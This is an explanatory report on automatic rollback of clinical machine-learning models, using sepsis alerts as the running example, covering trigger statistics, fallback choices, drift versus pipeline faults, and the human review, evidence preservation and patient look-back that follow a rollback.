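# After an automatic model rollback: human review, post-mortems, and telling data drift from code bugs

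## What is an automatic model rollback, and what does it leave undone?

An automatic model rollback is a safeguard for machine-learning models in routine use. Software tracks some measure of how the model is doing. When that measure crosses a set limit, called the trigger, the software replaces the model with an earlier version or some other fallback, without waiting for a person to decide. The idea comes from ordinary software engineering, where teams release a new version to a small share of users first and reverse the release if it goes badly. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to models whose data change over time.

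Cloud companies sell automatic rollback as a ready-made feature. AWS's *Auto-Rollback Configuration and Monitoring* describes how it works in Amazon's SageMaker service. A customer attaches alarms to a newly released model, and if any alarm trips during the monitoring period, all traffic returns to the old version. The sample alarms cover the rate of failed requests and the response time, with a limit of 100 milliseconds for the latter. Customers can add their own metrics, and a hospital would need to, because neither sample alarm detects a wrong answer that is returned quickly and without an error message.

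### A sepsis alert, link by link

A deployed model is a chain of source records, the code that prepares data from them, the model file, the serving code that runs it, a decision threshold, and the person who acts on the result. Sepsis, a dysregulated response to infection that kills about 11 million people a year, is a good running example because early treatment helps and early signs are hard to read. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes the whole chain for COMPOSER, a sepsis model that UC San Diego Health switched on in two emergency departments in December 2022.

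The electronic health record holds vital signs, laboratory results, medications and existing illnesses. Every hour a cloud platform pulls these for each patient and prepares the model's inputs, or features. The model file, a neural network, turns the features into a risk score for sepsis beginning within the next four hours. If a patient's data differ too much from the training data, the output is "indeterminate" instead. Serving code then writes the score back to the record, along with the features that contributed most to it. The team set the alert threshold to catch 80% of sepsis cases.

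An alert above that threshold appears when a nurse opens the chart. The nurse can reply that there is no sign of infection, that treatment has already started, or that a doctor will be told immediately. The first reply silences the alert for that patient for 8 hours, and either of the others silences it for 12.

In the first five months, nurses chose to notify a doctor in about 55% of cases. Over the same period, 9.5% of sepsis patients died in hospital, compared with the 11.4% projected from earlier months. The before-and-after comparison had no control group, so the true effect could be smaller. Still, withdrawing such an alert would probably do some harm.

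Different people look after different links in the chain, and often nobody sees all of it. According to *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025), in commercial systems data engineers maintain the data pipeline, machine-learning engineers run the model and its serving code, and business staff own the decisions. In a hospital, at least a records vendor, a laboratory and a nursing service are also involved.

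### How to tell whether the model is working

In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested another sepsis model, version 2 of the one that the records company Epic supplies to hundreds of US hospitals. Their data covered 31,951 hospital stays near Boston, 1,049 of them with sepsis.

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the alert catches. At a threshold of 25 on the model's 0-to-100 scale, it was 62%, or about 650 of the 1,049 cases. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease who don't trigger the alert. It was 87.6%, and the other 12.4% amounted to about 3,800 false alarms, roughly six for every true one. Lowering the threshold catches more cases but adds more false alarms.

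AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. It does not depend on any one threshold. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. For the same model and patients, Tuttle and colleagues got 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score (for sepsis patients, the highest in the eight hours before onset) and 0.62 when they judged every prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours. An apparent fall in AUROC therefore means little until someone has checked that both values were calculated the same way.

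Calibration is the match between predicted risks and observed rates. If a well-calibrated model gives a group of patients a 20% risk of sepsis, about 20% of them develop it. AUROC depends only on how the model ranks patients, so it may not reveal a calibration failure. If every predicted risk doubles, the ranking stays the same, but far more patients cross the threshold. Epic's score is not a probability, so a score of 30 does not mean a 30% risk, and a hospital has to work out the sepsis rate at each score before it can judge calibration.

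The Brier score combines ranking and calibration in one number. For each patient, take the predicted probability *p*, subtract the outcome *y* (1 for sepsis, 0 for none), and square the result; the score is the average over all *N* patients:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ(*p* − *y*)²

A lower score is better. A prediction of 0.8 adds 0.04 to the sum if sepsis follows and 0.64 if it does not. When a condition is rare, a useless model can still score well. If 3.3% of patients develop sepsis, a model that gives everyone a 3.3% risk scores about 0.03.

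### What a rollback replaces and what stays in place

Suppose the San Diego team released a new version of COMPOSER, the new version's measured sensitivity fell, and software restored the old version. (Boussina and colleagues report no such event.) The switch is brief. The software stops sending features to the new model file, loads the earlier file, and directs the next hourly run to it.

The rollback also restores the threshold only if the engineers stored it with the model version. Otherwise, the old model runs with the new model's threshold, and the mismatch can be serious. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) studied version 2 of Epic's sepsis model at four US health systems, each of which had tuned it to local data. The threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at one system and 37 at another.

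A rollback does not repair the data feeds, so someone has to do that separately. If the laboratory's interface has started to drop results for lactate, a blood marker of poor circulation, the restored model's input will have the same gaps. Sadeghian and colleagues therefore designed their software to block all retraining after corrupted data triggers a rollback, until the inputs have looked clean for 200 records in a row or a long time limit runs out.

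A rollback also leaves stored feature values unchanged. A feature such as "lowest blood pressure in the past 24 hours" will stay at a false zero for a full day after the feed recovers, unless someone recalculates it.

Decisions made using the faulty model also remain after a rollback. Some patients have had antibiotics they did not need, and others may have gone home because no alert appeared. Records of those decisions can then become inputs to the restored model. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak et al., 2020) describes Duke University's Sepsis Watch, which uses antibiotic treatment and lactate tests as inputs because both can mean that a doctor suspects sepsis. Epic's version 1 also used antibiotics as a predictor. If a faulty model prompts a course of antibiotics, the restored model may well count it as evidence of infection.

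A rollback also leaves the nurses' replies to earlier alerts in place. A nurse who dismissed a false alert at noon may have silenced the alert until eight in the evening, and that setting is stored in the record system, not in the model file. A correct warning from the restored model at three o'clock might therefore never appear. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence after every alert, AUROC per prediction fell from 0.62 to 0.53, probably because early false alarms suppressed later true ones.

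Staff habits are harder to measure, and the best evidence comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible polyps on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors. After AI came into routine use, the doctors found adenomas (precancerous growths) in 22.4% of colonoscopies done without it, down from 28.4% before. The study compared two three-month periods without randomizing, so a change in the mix of patients could explain some of the drop. A prospective trial of 5,013 colonoscopies, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026), found no significant change in unassisted polyp detection. Loss of skill is therefore possible but not established. Neither study examined what happens when alerts are suddenly removed.

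### Earlier model, simple rule, or no model

An earlier model is the obvious fallback because staff know it and the alerts continue, but it is usually a worse model. In the study by Wong and colleagues, which covered 227,091 encounters across four health systems, AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for Epic's version 2 and from 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1. With thresholds set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of version 2's alerts were correct, compared with 7% to 14% of version 1's. Going back would mean roughly twice as many false alarms for each case caught. All four sites kept version 1 scoring silently after the change for research, and the same arrangement would give a hospital a fallback with a current record of performance.

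A simple rule, such as the qSOFA score, needs much less machinery. qSOFA counts three bedside signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and confusion. It uses no laboratory results, and a nurse can work it out by hand, so it still works when a data feed breaks. *Recent advances in early screening and diagnosis of sepsis*, a review, advises against using qSOFA alone as the main screening tool because it can miss patients in the early stage of deterioration. In *Performance of the National Early Warning Score 2 for diagnosing bacterial sepsis*, a study of 120 patients at one centre in Vietnam, qSOFA reached an AUROC of 0.73 and the longer NEWS2 score reached 0.75. The study was too small, and its patients too different from the American ones, to compare these results with Epic's figures. Rules can also give staff too many false alarms. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify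 patients with severe sepsis* (2016) mentions an earlier rule-based tool at the same institution, whose performance the hospital had overestimated, and a triage process that raised so many false alarms that clinicians disengaged.

Running no model makes sense when nobody can trust the inputs, or when the model was adding little. The downside depends on how much care relies on the alert. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to test both Epic versions silently, side by side, but couldn't because their hospitals depended on the alerts for clinical care.

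### Drift, bugs and faults

Whichever fallback is running, somebody has to find out what went wrong, and the terms used for this are inconsistent. Shankar and Parameswaran (2021) point out in *Towards Observability for Production Machine Learning Pipelines* that researchers have named many kinds of shift, often with conflicting definitions. The rest of this report uses the terms as follows.

| Term | Meaning | Sepsis example |
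|---|---|---|
| Input shift | Any change in the data a model receives, whatever caused it | The median lactate value reaching the model drops by a third |
| Data drift | A change in the world (patients, behaviour, practice) that alters the inputs or their relation to outcomes | A new cancer clinic sends the emergency department more patients with weak immune systems |
| Concept drift | The kind of data drift in which the same inputs come to predict different outcomes | Doctors begin treating infections earlier, and fewer patients with the same vital signs go on to develop sepsis |
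| Code bug | A fault in software or configuration, in the model's own code or in the systems that feed and serve it | An engineer copies another hospital's threshold into the settings, and most alerts stop |
| Pipeline fault | A code bug or failed job that changes how data are recorded or prepared, so that the model receives wrong values | A job fails to match laboratory results to patients, and the code fills in a normal lactate for each |

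*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to distinguish data drift from pipeline faults. Here, *X* is a patient's true state, *X\** is the recorded version, and *Y* is the outcome. The model's prediction depends only on *X\**. Data drift is a change in how common different values of *X* are, or in how *Y* depends on *X*. The second kind of change, called concept drift, can happen without any input shift. A pipeline fault changes how *X* becomes *X\** while the patients stay the same. Monitoring software reads only *X\**, so drift and pipeline faults can look alike.

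Many authors use "data drift" for any input shift. The *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence Glossary* from the FDA, the US medical regulator, defines it as a change in the distribution of input data and includes changes in how people collect the data. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026), written for an expert group at the British regulator, uses the term even more broadly. One of its examples is a software update to mammography machines that altered the images and tripled the rate at which an unchanged AI system recalled women for further tests.

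The broad sense is reasonable for a regulator, since patients are at risk whatever the cause. But it obscures the cause, which an investigator most needs to know because the remedies differ. A change in patients may call for retraining, whereas a failed job needs to be repaired before any retraining, or the model will learn the fault. The mammography case fits neither category, since no code had failed and the women had not changed. Rotalinti and colleagues' remedy is to reset the decision threshold for the new software version.

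### Why a person still has to look

A rollback limits harm because fewer patients pass through the suspect model, but it does not establish a cause. If the number of alerts returns to normal the next morning, the new version may have had a bug, or the earlier model may not use the feature that broke, in which case the feed is still sending wrong values to every other tool that reads it. A normal number of alerts does not prove recovery either, because outcomes can take days to confirm. San Diego's definition of sepsis, for example, requires at least four days of intravenous antibiotics. If performance stays poor, a problem in the data feeds or a change in the patient population becomes more likely, but the rollback does not show which. Someone still has to find the cause before anyone retrains the model or puts the new version back, and to identify the patients whom the faulty version missed.

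## What triggers a rollback, and when is it the wrong move?

Every automatic rollback starts with a measurement, which can be misleading. The trigger may fire too late, leaving patients with a faulty model, or fire by chance and replace a working model with one that is usually worse.

### What software can measure, and how soon

Sadeghian and colleagues separate measurements by when they become available. In their design, software can check feature values as each patient's data arrives, so corrupted inputs can trigger a rollback immediately. Any comparison of accuracy has to wait for confirmed outcomes.

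That comparison takes place during the trial on a small share of cases, known as a canary release. The software reverses the release if the new model does worse than the old one by more than a set margin. Small shares suit a website with millions of visitors better than a hospital. If a hospital has 20 sepsis cases a week and gives the new model a tenth of its patients, the model will score about two sepsis cases a week and take about ten weeks to score 20. A canary release can quickly expose a crash or a blank output, but in a hospital it reveals a loss of accuracy slowly. Running the new model silently on every patient is faster, though it can't show how staff respond to alerts.

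Once a model is in full use, the simplest outcome-based trigger is a performance floor, where the software withdraws the model if a measure such as sensitivity falls below a fixed value. A control chart instead sets its limits from the model's past performance, commonly at three standard deviations either side of the average. If average sensitivity is 0.80 and each measurement uses 20 cases, one standard deviation is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 20), or about 0.09, so the lower limit is about 0.53. A variant, the CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart, adds up the shortfalls from week to week, so it can detect a small, persistent decline that never crosses the ordinary limit.

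While outcomes are unavailable, a team can monitor the predictions themselves. In *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice*, Faust, Wilson and colleagues describe how Mayo Clinic does this for Control Tower, a model that predicts which inpatients need palliative care. The model runs about 80,000 times a day on 126 features. A web application compares the past two weeks of predicted risks and values for each feature with the training data. It also counts daily calls to the model, because zero calls probably means a broken pipeline. Staff respond to problems manually. Four team members take monthly turns checking the application every Monday and Thursday, usually for five to ten minutes. In the worst case, clinicians see a red notice not to use the tool until it is fixed.

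Such proxies are quick but indirect. Predicted risks may rise because sicker patients have arrived, and they may stay level during concept drift.

### How often a working model fails the test

Take a sepsis model that truly catches 80% of cases. Each week, software checks it on 20 confirmed cases and withdraws it if measured sensitivity is below 0.65, which means that it caught 12 or fewer. The number caught, *X*, follows a binomial distribution, so the chance of such a week is

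P(*X* ≤ 12) = Σ C(20, *k*) × 0.8^*k* × 0.2^(20 − *k*), for *k* from 0 to 12, ≈ 0.032

Each week, the software has a 3.2% risk of triggering a false rollback. If the weeks are independent, the probability of at least one false rollback within a year is 1 − (1 − 0.032)^52, or about 82%.

There are several ways to lower that figure, and all of them take time. The last two columns below show the case where sensitivity really does fall to 0.60 and the alert misses four more cases a week than before.

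| Rule for withdrawing the model | False rollback within a year | Average delay after a real fall | Extra cases missed by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.65 on 20 cases, checked weekly | 82% | 1.7 weeks | 7 |
| Below 0.65 on 40 cases, checked every two weeks | 19% | 2.9 weeks | 12 |
| Below 0.65 on 20 cases, two weeks in a row | 5% | 4.6 weeks | 19 |
| Below 0.65 on 80 cases, checked every four weeks | 0.7% | 5.1 weeks | 20 |
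| Below 0.50 on 20 cases, checked weekly | 3% | 7.8 weeks | 31 |

The delays are counted from the start of a checking period and exclude the days needed to confirm each case. Lowering the floor is the worst option here, because the two-week rule has nearly the same false-alarm risk and triggers a rollback about three weeks sooner. Pooling 80 cases is even better at preventing false rollbacks, with only a few days' more delay. But two bad weeks in a row are more likely than the table implies, because real weeks are not fully independent. For example, a winter virus that makes sepsis harder to recognize will probably last more than a week.

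The right choice also depends on the fallback. If the earlier model is almost as good, a false rollback does little harm and a hospital can use the quick rule. If the fallback is no alert at all, slower rules look better.

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, argue that hospitals should fix such error rates in advance by treating each check as a hypothesis test. The software reports a problem only if the new data would be improbable had performance fallen by no more than a tolerable margin. A separate test checks for changes in the data, because inputs can shift without making the model worse. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA had any plan for surveillance after release. The error rate for each test also has to account for repeated testing.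 To keep the yearly risk of a false alarm at 5%, every weekly test would need an error rate of about 0.1%.

### AEGIS: four decisions and an alarm

The 0.65 floor in the example comes from Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*. They chose it to match the pooled sensitivity of the early warning scores that hospitals already use, reasoning that a learned model should do no worse. The AEGIS software oversees medical models that developers retrain repeatedly. After each retraining, it checks separately whether the new model is fit for release and whether the model already in use is still safe.

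The possible decisions about the new model are checked in order, and the first one whose conditions apply is returned. The alarm runs in parallel and applies only to the model in use.

| Output | Model judged | Conditions in the sepsis version |
|---|---|---|
| REJECT | New | Sensitivity below 0.65 on a fixed set of test patients |
| CLINICAL REVIEW | New | Sensitivity below 0.66, specificity below 0.60, or sensitivity more than 0.015 below that of the first approved model |
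| CONDITIONAL APPROVAL | New | Drift score between 0.30 and 0.70, or a concern about fairness or explainability |
| APPROVE | New | All checks passed |
| ALARM | In use | Sensitivity below 0.65 on the newest batch of patients, or 0.02 to 0.03 below its result on the fixed test set, or a drift score above 0.90 |

The model must also meet other safety floors, such as a negative predictive value (the share of negative predictions that are correct) of at least 0.90. The drift score is the proportion of the 34 monitored features whose distribution has changed. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test checks each feature by measuring the largest gap between its old and new cumulative distributions, using a stricter significance threshold because there are 34 tests.

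An ALARM calls for an investigation and may require a report to a regulator, but it does not trigger a rollback. The most serious output is REJECT with ALARM, which means the model in use looks unsafe and the newly trained one is no better.

The sepsis experiment used public records of 20,336 intensive-care patients from one hospital. Afdideh and colleagues set aside 4,067 patients as a fixed test set, trained a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) on 8,134 others, and retrained it ten times as new batches arrived. They used real data for the first five batches, then mixed or distorted the data in the next five to produce particular outputs.

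| Round | New data | Sensitivity of new model | Drift score | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Real patients from the same hospital | 0.723–0.753 | 0.000 | APPROVE |
| 6 | Half the patients from a second hospital | 0.809 | 0.412 | CONDITIONAL APPROVAL |
| 7 | Clean batch, added to round 6's mixed data | 0.702 | 0.000 | CLINICAL REVIEW |
| 8 | 100 patients with all 34 features distorted | 0.697 | 1.000 | APPROVE + ALARM |
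| 9 | Clean batch | 0.824 | 0.029 | APPROVE |
| 10 | 25,000 records with noise and many false labels | 0.428 | 1.000 | REJECT + ALARM |

All the intended outputs appeared, so the logic runs as designed, but it is less clear whether the design is right. Round 8's model caught slightly fewer cases than round 7's, yet AEGIS approved it and sent round 7's to clinicians, because the full system defers the comparison with the first approved model when the alarm fires. A hospital might well prefer to scrutinize a new model more closely while the old one is having problems.

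The decision in round 7 was also borderline. If sepsis was as common in the test set as in the first training data, the 0.021 drop that sent the model to review amounted to seven or eight patients. Afdideh and colleagues redrew the test patients at random 1,000 times, and only 59% of the draws led to the same decision.

One part of the study tested the drift score on a real difference between two hospitals, without distorting the data. With at least 50 patients per batch, the score ranked batches from the second hospital above batches from the first almost perfectly. But for the second hospital, it crossed the 0.30 threshold in none of the 100-patient batches, 11% of the 200-patient batches and all of the 500-patient batches. A small hospital would therefore have to wait for more patients or set a lower threshold. The score raised no false alarms in 100 batches of 500 patients from the first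 hospital. That is encouraging, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3% per batch, roughly that of the weekly floor above.

Afdideh and colleagues recommend replacing simple cut-offs with confidence intervals when a sample falls below about 500. For sensitivity, the number of sepsis cases matters more than the number of patients. At the sepsis rate in the Boston data that Tuttle and colleagues used, 500 hospital stays would include only about 16 cases. Even with 20 cases, catching 12 is consistent with a true sensitivity anywhere from 36% to 81%.

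A test on stored data leaves out much of what makes monitoring hard. All the outcomes were available at once, whereas a hospital has to wait for them. The features covered each patient's whole stay, and one of the most influential was the length of that stay, which nobody knows when a live prediction is due. No clinician acted on an alert, so treatment could not change the outcomes used in the next check. The drift score covers only inputs, so it would miss concept drift. The study did not measure how much staff time the reviews would take. Its thresholds are illustrative, and a manufacturer would need a formal risk analysis to set real ones.

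### Withholding a prediction instead of a model

A rollback changes the tool for every patient, including those for whom it was working. COMPOSER, the San Diego sepsis model, has a narrower safeguard. It outputs "indeterminate" when a patient's data do not closely resemble stored examples of either septic or non-septic patients. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) introduced this safeguard before the hospital put the model into use.

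Across more than 6 million predictions, the sepsis model COMPOSER withheld about 20% of those for patients without sepsis and 8% of those for patients with it. In the median cohort, it withheld every relevant prediction for 1.1% of septic patients, leaving them no chance of a warning. At a second hospital, COMPOSER produced 78% to 85% fewer false alarms than an ordinary neural network. The two models also differed in other ways, so withholding predictions may not account for the whole reduction.

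Shashikumar and colleagues concede that it is not obvious how a nurse should treat an indeterminate result differently from a low score. They also suggest using the weekly or monthly rate of indeterminate results to trigger a planned change to the model. That seems sensible, since the rate can be calculated without knowing patient outcomes and would probably jump if a data feed broke.

Hospitals that can't inspect the inner workings of a commercial radiology model can compare its answers with those of other models. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) trained five models to detect brain bleeds on CT scans and counted how many agreed with an FDA-cleared product on each scan. Full agreement gives the radiologist more confidence in the product's answer. Low agreement is a warning to read the scan without relying on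 the product. The warning appears if two or fewer of the five models agree with a positive finding, or if none agree with a negative one.

Of 2,919 scans, the product was right on 51% with all five extra models agreeing and on 29% with only some agreeing. It was wrong on the other 592. On 138 of those, all five extra models made the same mistake, mostly on very faint bleeds or features that closely resembled bleeding. Those 138 scans were under 5% of the total but nearly a quarter of the errors, so agreement among models is weaker evidence than it may appear.

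The value of a warning depends heavily on how common bleeding is. The table compares the rate of false alarms with the accuracy that would be gained if radiologists corrected every error the warnings flag.

| Share of scans with bleeding | Product reports bleeding: gain / false alarms | Product reports none: gain / false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.7% / 0.89% | 3.4% / 1.1% |
| 15% | 11% / 0.45% | 1.4% / 1.3% |
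| 5% | 38% / 0.14% | 0.41% / 1.4% |

Where bleeding is rare, the product's negative results are already 98% accurate, and warnings about them mostly waste time. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, a follow-up policy brief by Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026), adds that performance differed by gender, age and racial group, probably because the training data underrepresented some patients.

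Fang and colleagues propose, but did not test, tracking agreement over weeks to detect a decline in the product. If a drop in agreement triggered a rollback, a new scanner that caused errors only in the five extra models could lead to the rollback of a product that still worked. If the scanner caused the same errors in all six models, agreement could stay high and the product would not be rolled back.

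### When going back does more harm

A rollback helps only if the fallback does better than the suspect model on that day's patients and data. Sadeghian and colleagues tested a combination of retraining, alerts and rollback on 13 data streams, eight of them real and five adapted from those. It did well on only some of them, though they had expected it to do well everywhere. When the evaluation counted one retraining as no worse than one wrong prediction, removing the canary stage, and rollback with it, improved the overall result on 11 streams. Policies that simply retrained did better even on a stream with deliberately corrupted inputs, which was designed to show the value of rollback. When retraining was penalized more heavily, the combination beat three simpler policies at once on four streams, within a limited range of penalties.

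Hospitals can rarely retrain so easily, because every new version needs validation. The scoring also treated all errors as equally serious. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that the earlier model is the cautious choice, because it fits current conditions less well when those conditions are really changing.

If a hospital retrained its sepsis model after opening a cancer clinic, a rollback would restore a version that had learned from few such patients. A fixed test set can hide this problem. In a second AEGIS experiment, the model outlined brain tumors on scans. The fixed test set came from patients who had already had treatment, but scans taken before surgery were then added to the training data. Between rounds 7 and 11, the score for overlap with experts' outlines fell from 0.742 to 0.707 on the fixed set but rose from 0.892 to 0.931 on the incoming scans. AEGIS rejected every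 new model from round 8 on. One of those models might have been better for a clinic that now treated mostly patients awaiting surgery.

A rollback can also fail because the data format has changed and the old software can no longer read its inputs. At Mayo, the laboratory adopted a new code for troponin, a blood marker of heart damage, and Faust and colleagues noticed that fewer and fewer troponin results were reaching Control Tower. They fixed this by linking the new code to the existing feature. Restoring a version of the software from before that fix would make the results disappear again. A hospital can guard against this by storing old model files separately from the code that prepares the data, and by regularly running the fallback on current records.

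The costliest published example of going back to untested software comes from Knight Capital, a US brokerage that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. No learned model was involved, and people made the change rather than software. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight installed new code on its order router in stages from July 27, 2012. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

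The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting attached to each order, that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005, Knight moved the code that told Power Peg when an order was complete and did not retest the rest of the function. The staged release offered little protection because the trading program that needed the new code did not start until August 1.

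That morning, flagged orders reached the eighth server and activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the market. An internal system had sent staff 97 e-mails mentioning the error before trading opened, but they were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. No automatic control halted the router. While looking for the cause, engineers removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Incoming orders still carried the flag, so those servers began to run Power Peg too.

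In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, and it eventually lost over $460 million. The SEC found that removing the new code "worsened the problem," but didn't give a separate figure for the damage this caused. The old code had become dangerous because the meaning of its input had changed. Disconnecting the router would have stopped the losses even if staff didn't know the cause, but Knight had no procedure for when to do that.

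## What should people do, and whom must they tell, after a rollback?

Knight's engineers had to improvise while the firm lost about $10 million a minute, but a hospital can plan most of its response in advance. *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026) recommends writing the plan before a tool goes live, including how to pause the tool and how staff will work without it. The white paper, from Duke University's health policy institute and its hospital system, draws on a workshop and calls with hospitals, vendors and regulators. It reports no widely adopted procedures for keeping patients safe when hospitals use clinical AI, so each hospital has to assemble its own.

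The table gives one workable order of steps for a sepsis alert that scores patients every hour. Most of the roles come from Duke Health, where every AI tool has a clinical owner and a model owner. The white paper sets no deadlines, so the times in the table are suggestions, except for the legal deadlines.

| Step | Who acts | By when |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm that the fallback works | Model owner | Within an hour |
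| Tell the clinicians who relied on the alert | Clinical owner | Within the same hour |
| Copy the evidence | Model owner and vendor | Before anyone repairs or restarts anything |
| Check patients now in the hospital | Ward doctors and nurses | The same shift |
| Grade the severity | A clinician from the AI governance team | The same day, and again after the look-back |
| Tell the vendor | Patient safety office | Within 24 hours |
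| Find all the affected patients | Patient safety office and a data analyst | First list in three days, chart review in two weeks |
| Open the investigation | Governance team | The next working day |
| Report to regulators | Vendor, hospital or both | The legal deadline |
| Set conditions for switching the model back on | Governance board | Before anyone tests a repair |

### The first hour

A rollback can fail halfway, for example by restoring the old model file without its threshold. The model owner should check each step from the incoming data to the nurse's screen. They should confirm that the version number and threshold match, that the last run scored as many patients as the department holds, that a few stored test patients get the same scores as last month, and that a test alert appears when someone opens a chart.

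If lactate results are also missing from the restored model's inputs, that model isn't safe to use. The model owner then needs the authority to switch to a bedside rule, or turn the alert off, without waiting for a meeting.

The message to clinicians has to address alerts that should have appeared but didn't. A nurse who has used the tool for two years may feel mildly reassured when no alert appears, and for some patients that reassurance was false. The message should state the hours when the scores were unreliable, what is running now, and what to do about patients already on the ward. It should leave out guesses about the cause, which are often wrong and can send staff looking in the wrong place.

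Staff should then check current patients by hand, starting with those who had a low score and have since become sicker. They also have to clear the 8- and 12-hour silences that nurses set in response to faulty alerts, after saving a copy of those settings.

### Evidence that a rollback can destroy

The safest rollback redirects traffic to the old version and leaves the withdrawn one intact but idle. Many systems do not keep the withdrawn version intact, and routine clean-up removes more of it in the following days.

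| Evidence | How it disappears | Why an investigator needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Model file | The old version overwrites it | To reproduce the wrong scores |
| Code and software libraries | An engineer installs a repair on the same server | To tell a fault in the code from a fault in the model |
| Raw inputs, as they arrived | The laboratory corrects a result, or a message queue empties itself | To see what the hospital's other systems really sent |
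| Prepared features | The next hourly run replaces them | To see what the model received, and where it first departs from the raw inputs |
| Outputs, including "indeterminate" results | The restored model writes new scores in the same field | To list who had which score, and when |
| Thresholds and silence settings | The rollback restores old values, or staff clear them | To detect correct scores that never became alerts |
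| Logs, including the trigger's own measurements | They expire, or a restart wipes them | To put releases, failed jobs and alarms in order |
| User actions | The record system keeps them under different retention rules | To learn whether anyone saw an alert and acted on it |

Raw inputs and prepared features are most useful as a pair. If the laboratory sent a lactate of 4.1 and the model received 1.0, the fault lies somewhere between the two. With only the features, an investigator sees a drop in lactate and can't tell whether the patients changed or the code did. (The tests that separate the two come later.)

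Storage is rarely a good reason to discard this material. Even Mayo Clinic's palliative-care model uses only about 10 million feature values a day. At eight bytes each, that is about 80 megabytes a day, or 7 gigabytes over three months.

Whoever makes the copy should set it to read-only, note the time, and store a checksum, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone edits the file. The copy contains patient records, so it needs the same access restrictions as the originals. If a vendor hosts the model, the hospital should ask the vendor in writing on the first day to suspend automatic deletion.

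### Grading severity and opening the investigation

The first severity grade should reflect the harm that could have happened, because nobody knows on the first day whether anyone was hurt. An alert that failed silently for three weeks deserves a high grade even if no injury has come to light, and a reviewer can lower the grade later.

An automatic rollback also belongs in the hospital's ordinary safety reporting system, even if no one was injured. Joyce and colleagues note that common definitions of a patient safety event include anything that could cause harm. Guidance issued in 2025 by the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI lists declining performance and near misses among such events. Because an automatic rollback doesn't prompt anyone to file a report, the software that performs it should open one.

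Duke Health has added an AI flag to its existing safety reports. When someone flags an event, a clinical reviewer and a monitor from the AI governance team join the usual safety review, along with the tool's clinical and model owners. The reviewer records the severity, the root cause, the steps taken and the potential for harm, even if none occurred. Dashboards sort events into harm, mitigated harm and near misses. Serious events go to the leaders of AI governance.

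Joyce and colleagues also advise keeping the people who oversee a tool separate from those who deployed it, where staffing allows. The engineer who released the faulty version knows it best but has the most to lose from the findings, so it makes sense for that engineer to give evidence and for somebody else to lead the investigation. The white paper describes what hospitals do but did not measure whether any of it reduces harm.

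### The look-back, patient by patient

Hospitals often learn of safety problems from patients and families, who seldom know that an AI tool played a part in their care. Missing alerts are even harder to report because there was nothing to see, so the hospital has to search for the affected patients itself.

In an invented case, a new version of the sepsis alert has a bug that attaches some lactate results to the wrong patients. The hospital has about 600 stays and 20 sepsis cases a week. The new version runs for three weeks, until sensitivity falls below the floor and software restores the old version.

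The time window for identifying affected people should start when the alert last demonstrably worked, which in this case is just before the release. Starting it when the trigger fired would leave out nearly everyone affected, since a trigger can take weeks to respond to a real fall in performance. If the cause is still unknown, the window should go back to the last period with confirmed good results. It should end about a day after the rollback, because stored 24-hour features and silenced alerts can prolong the fault's effects.

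An analyst now re-scores the three weeks by running the stored inputs through a chosen version of the software. The earlier version is a good choice because it is available at once and its performance is known. The analyst first matches each lactate result to the right patient, then compares the resulting alerts with those that nurses received.

To avoid hindsight, the replay must use only the data that had arrived by each hour, and it must apply the same silencing rules as the live alert. Once a real alert has led to antibiotics, the patient's later data reflect that treatment, so the comparison is most reliable up to the first hour when the two versions disagree.

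| Faulty version | Working version, on replay | Patients | With confirmed sepsis | What to look for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alert | Alert | 50 | 13 | Late or absent treatment |
| Alert | No alert | 15 | 1 | Unneeded antibiotics and tests |
| Alert | Alert | 200 | 35 | Alerts that came hours late |
| No alert | No alert | 1,535 | 11 | Sepsis that both versions missed |

By these figures, the faulty version caught 36 of the 60 sepsis cases (60%), and the working version would have caught 48 (80%). The first two rows contain 65 patients. At half an hour a chart, one reviewer could read them all in about four working days, then turn to the late alerts. The 11 patients in the last row may also have had poor care, but the bug didn't cause it.

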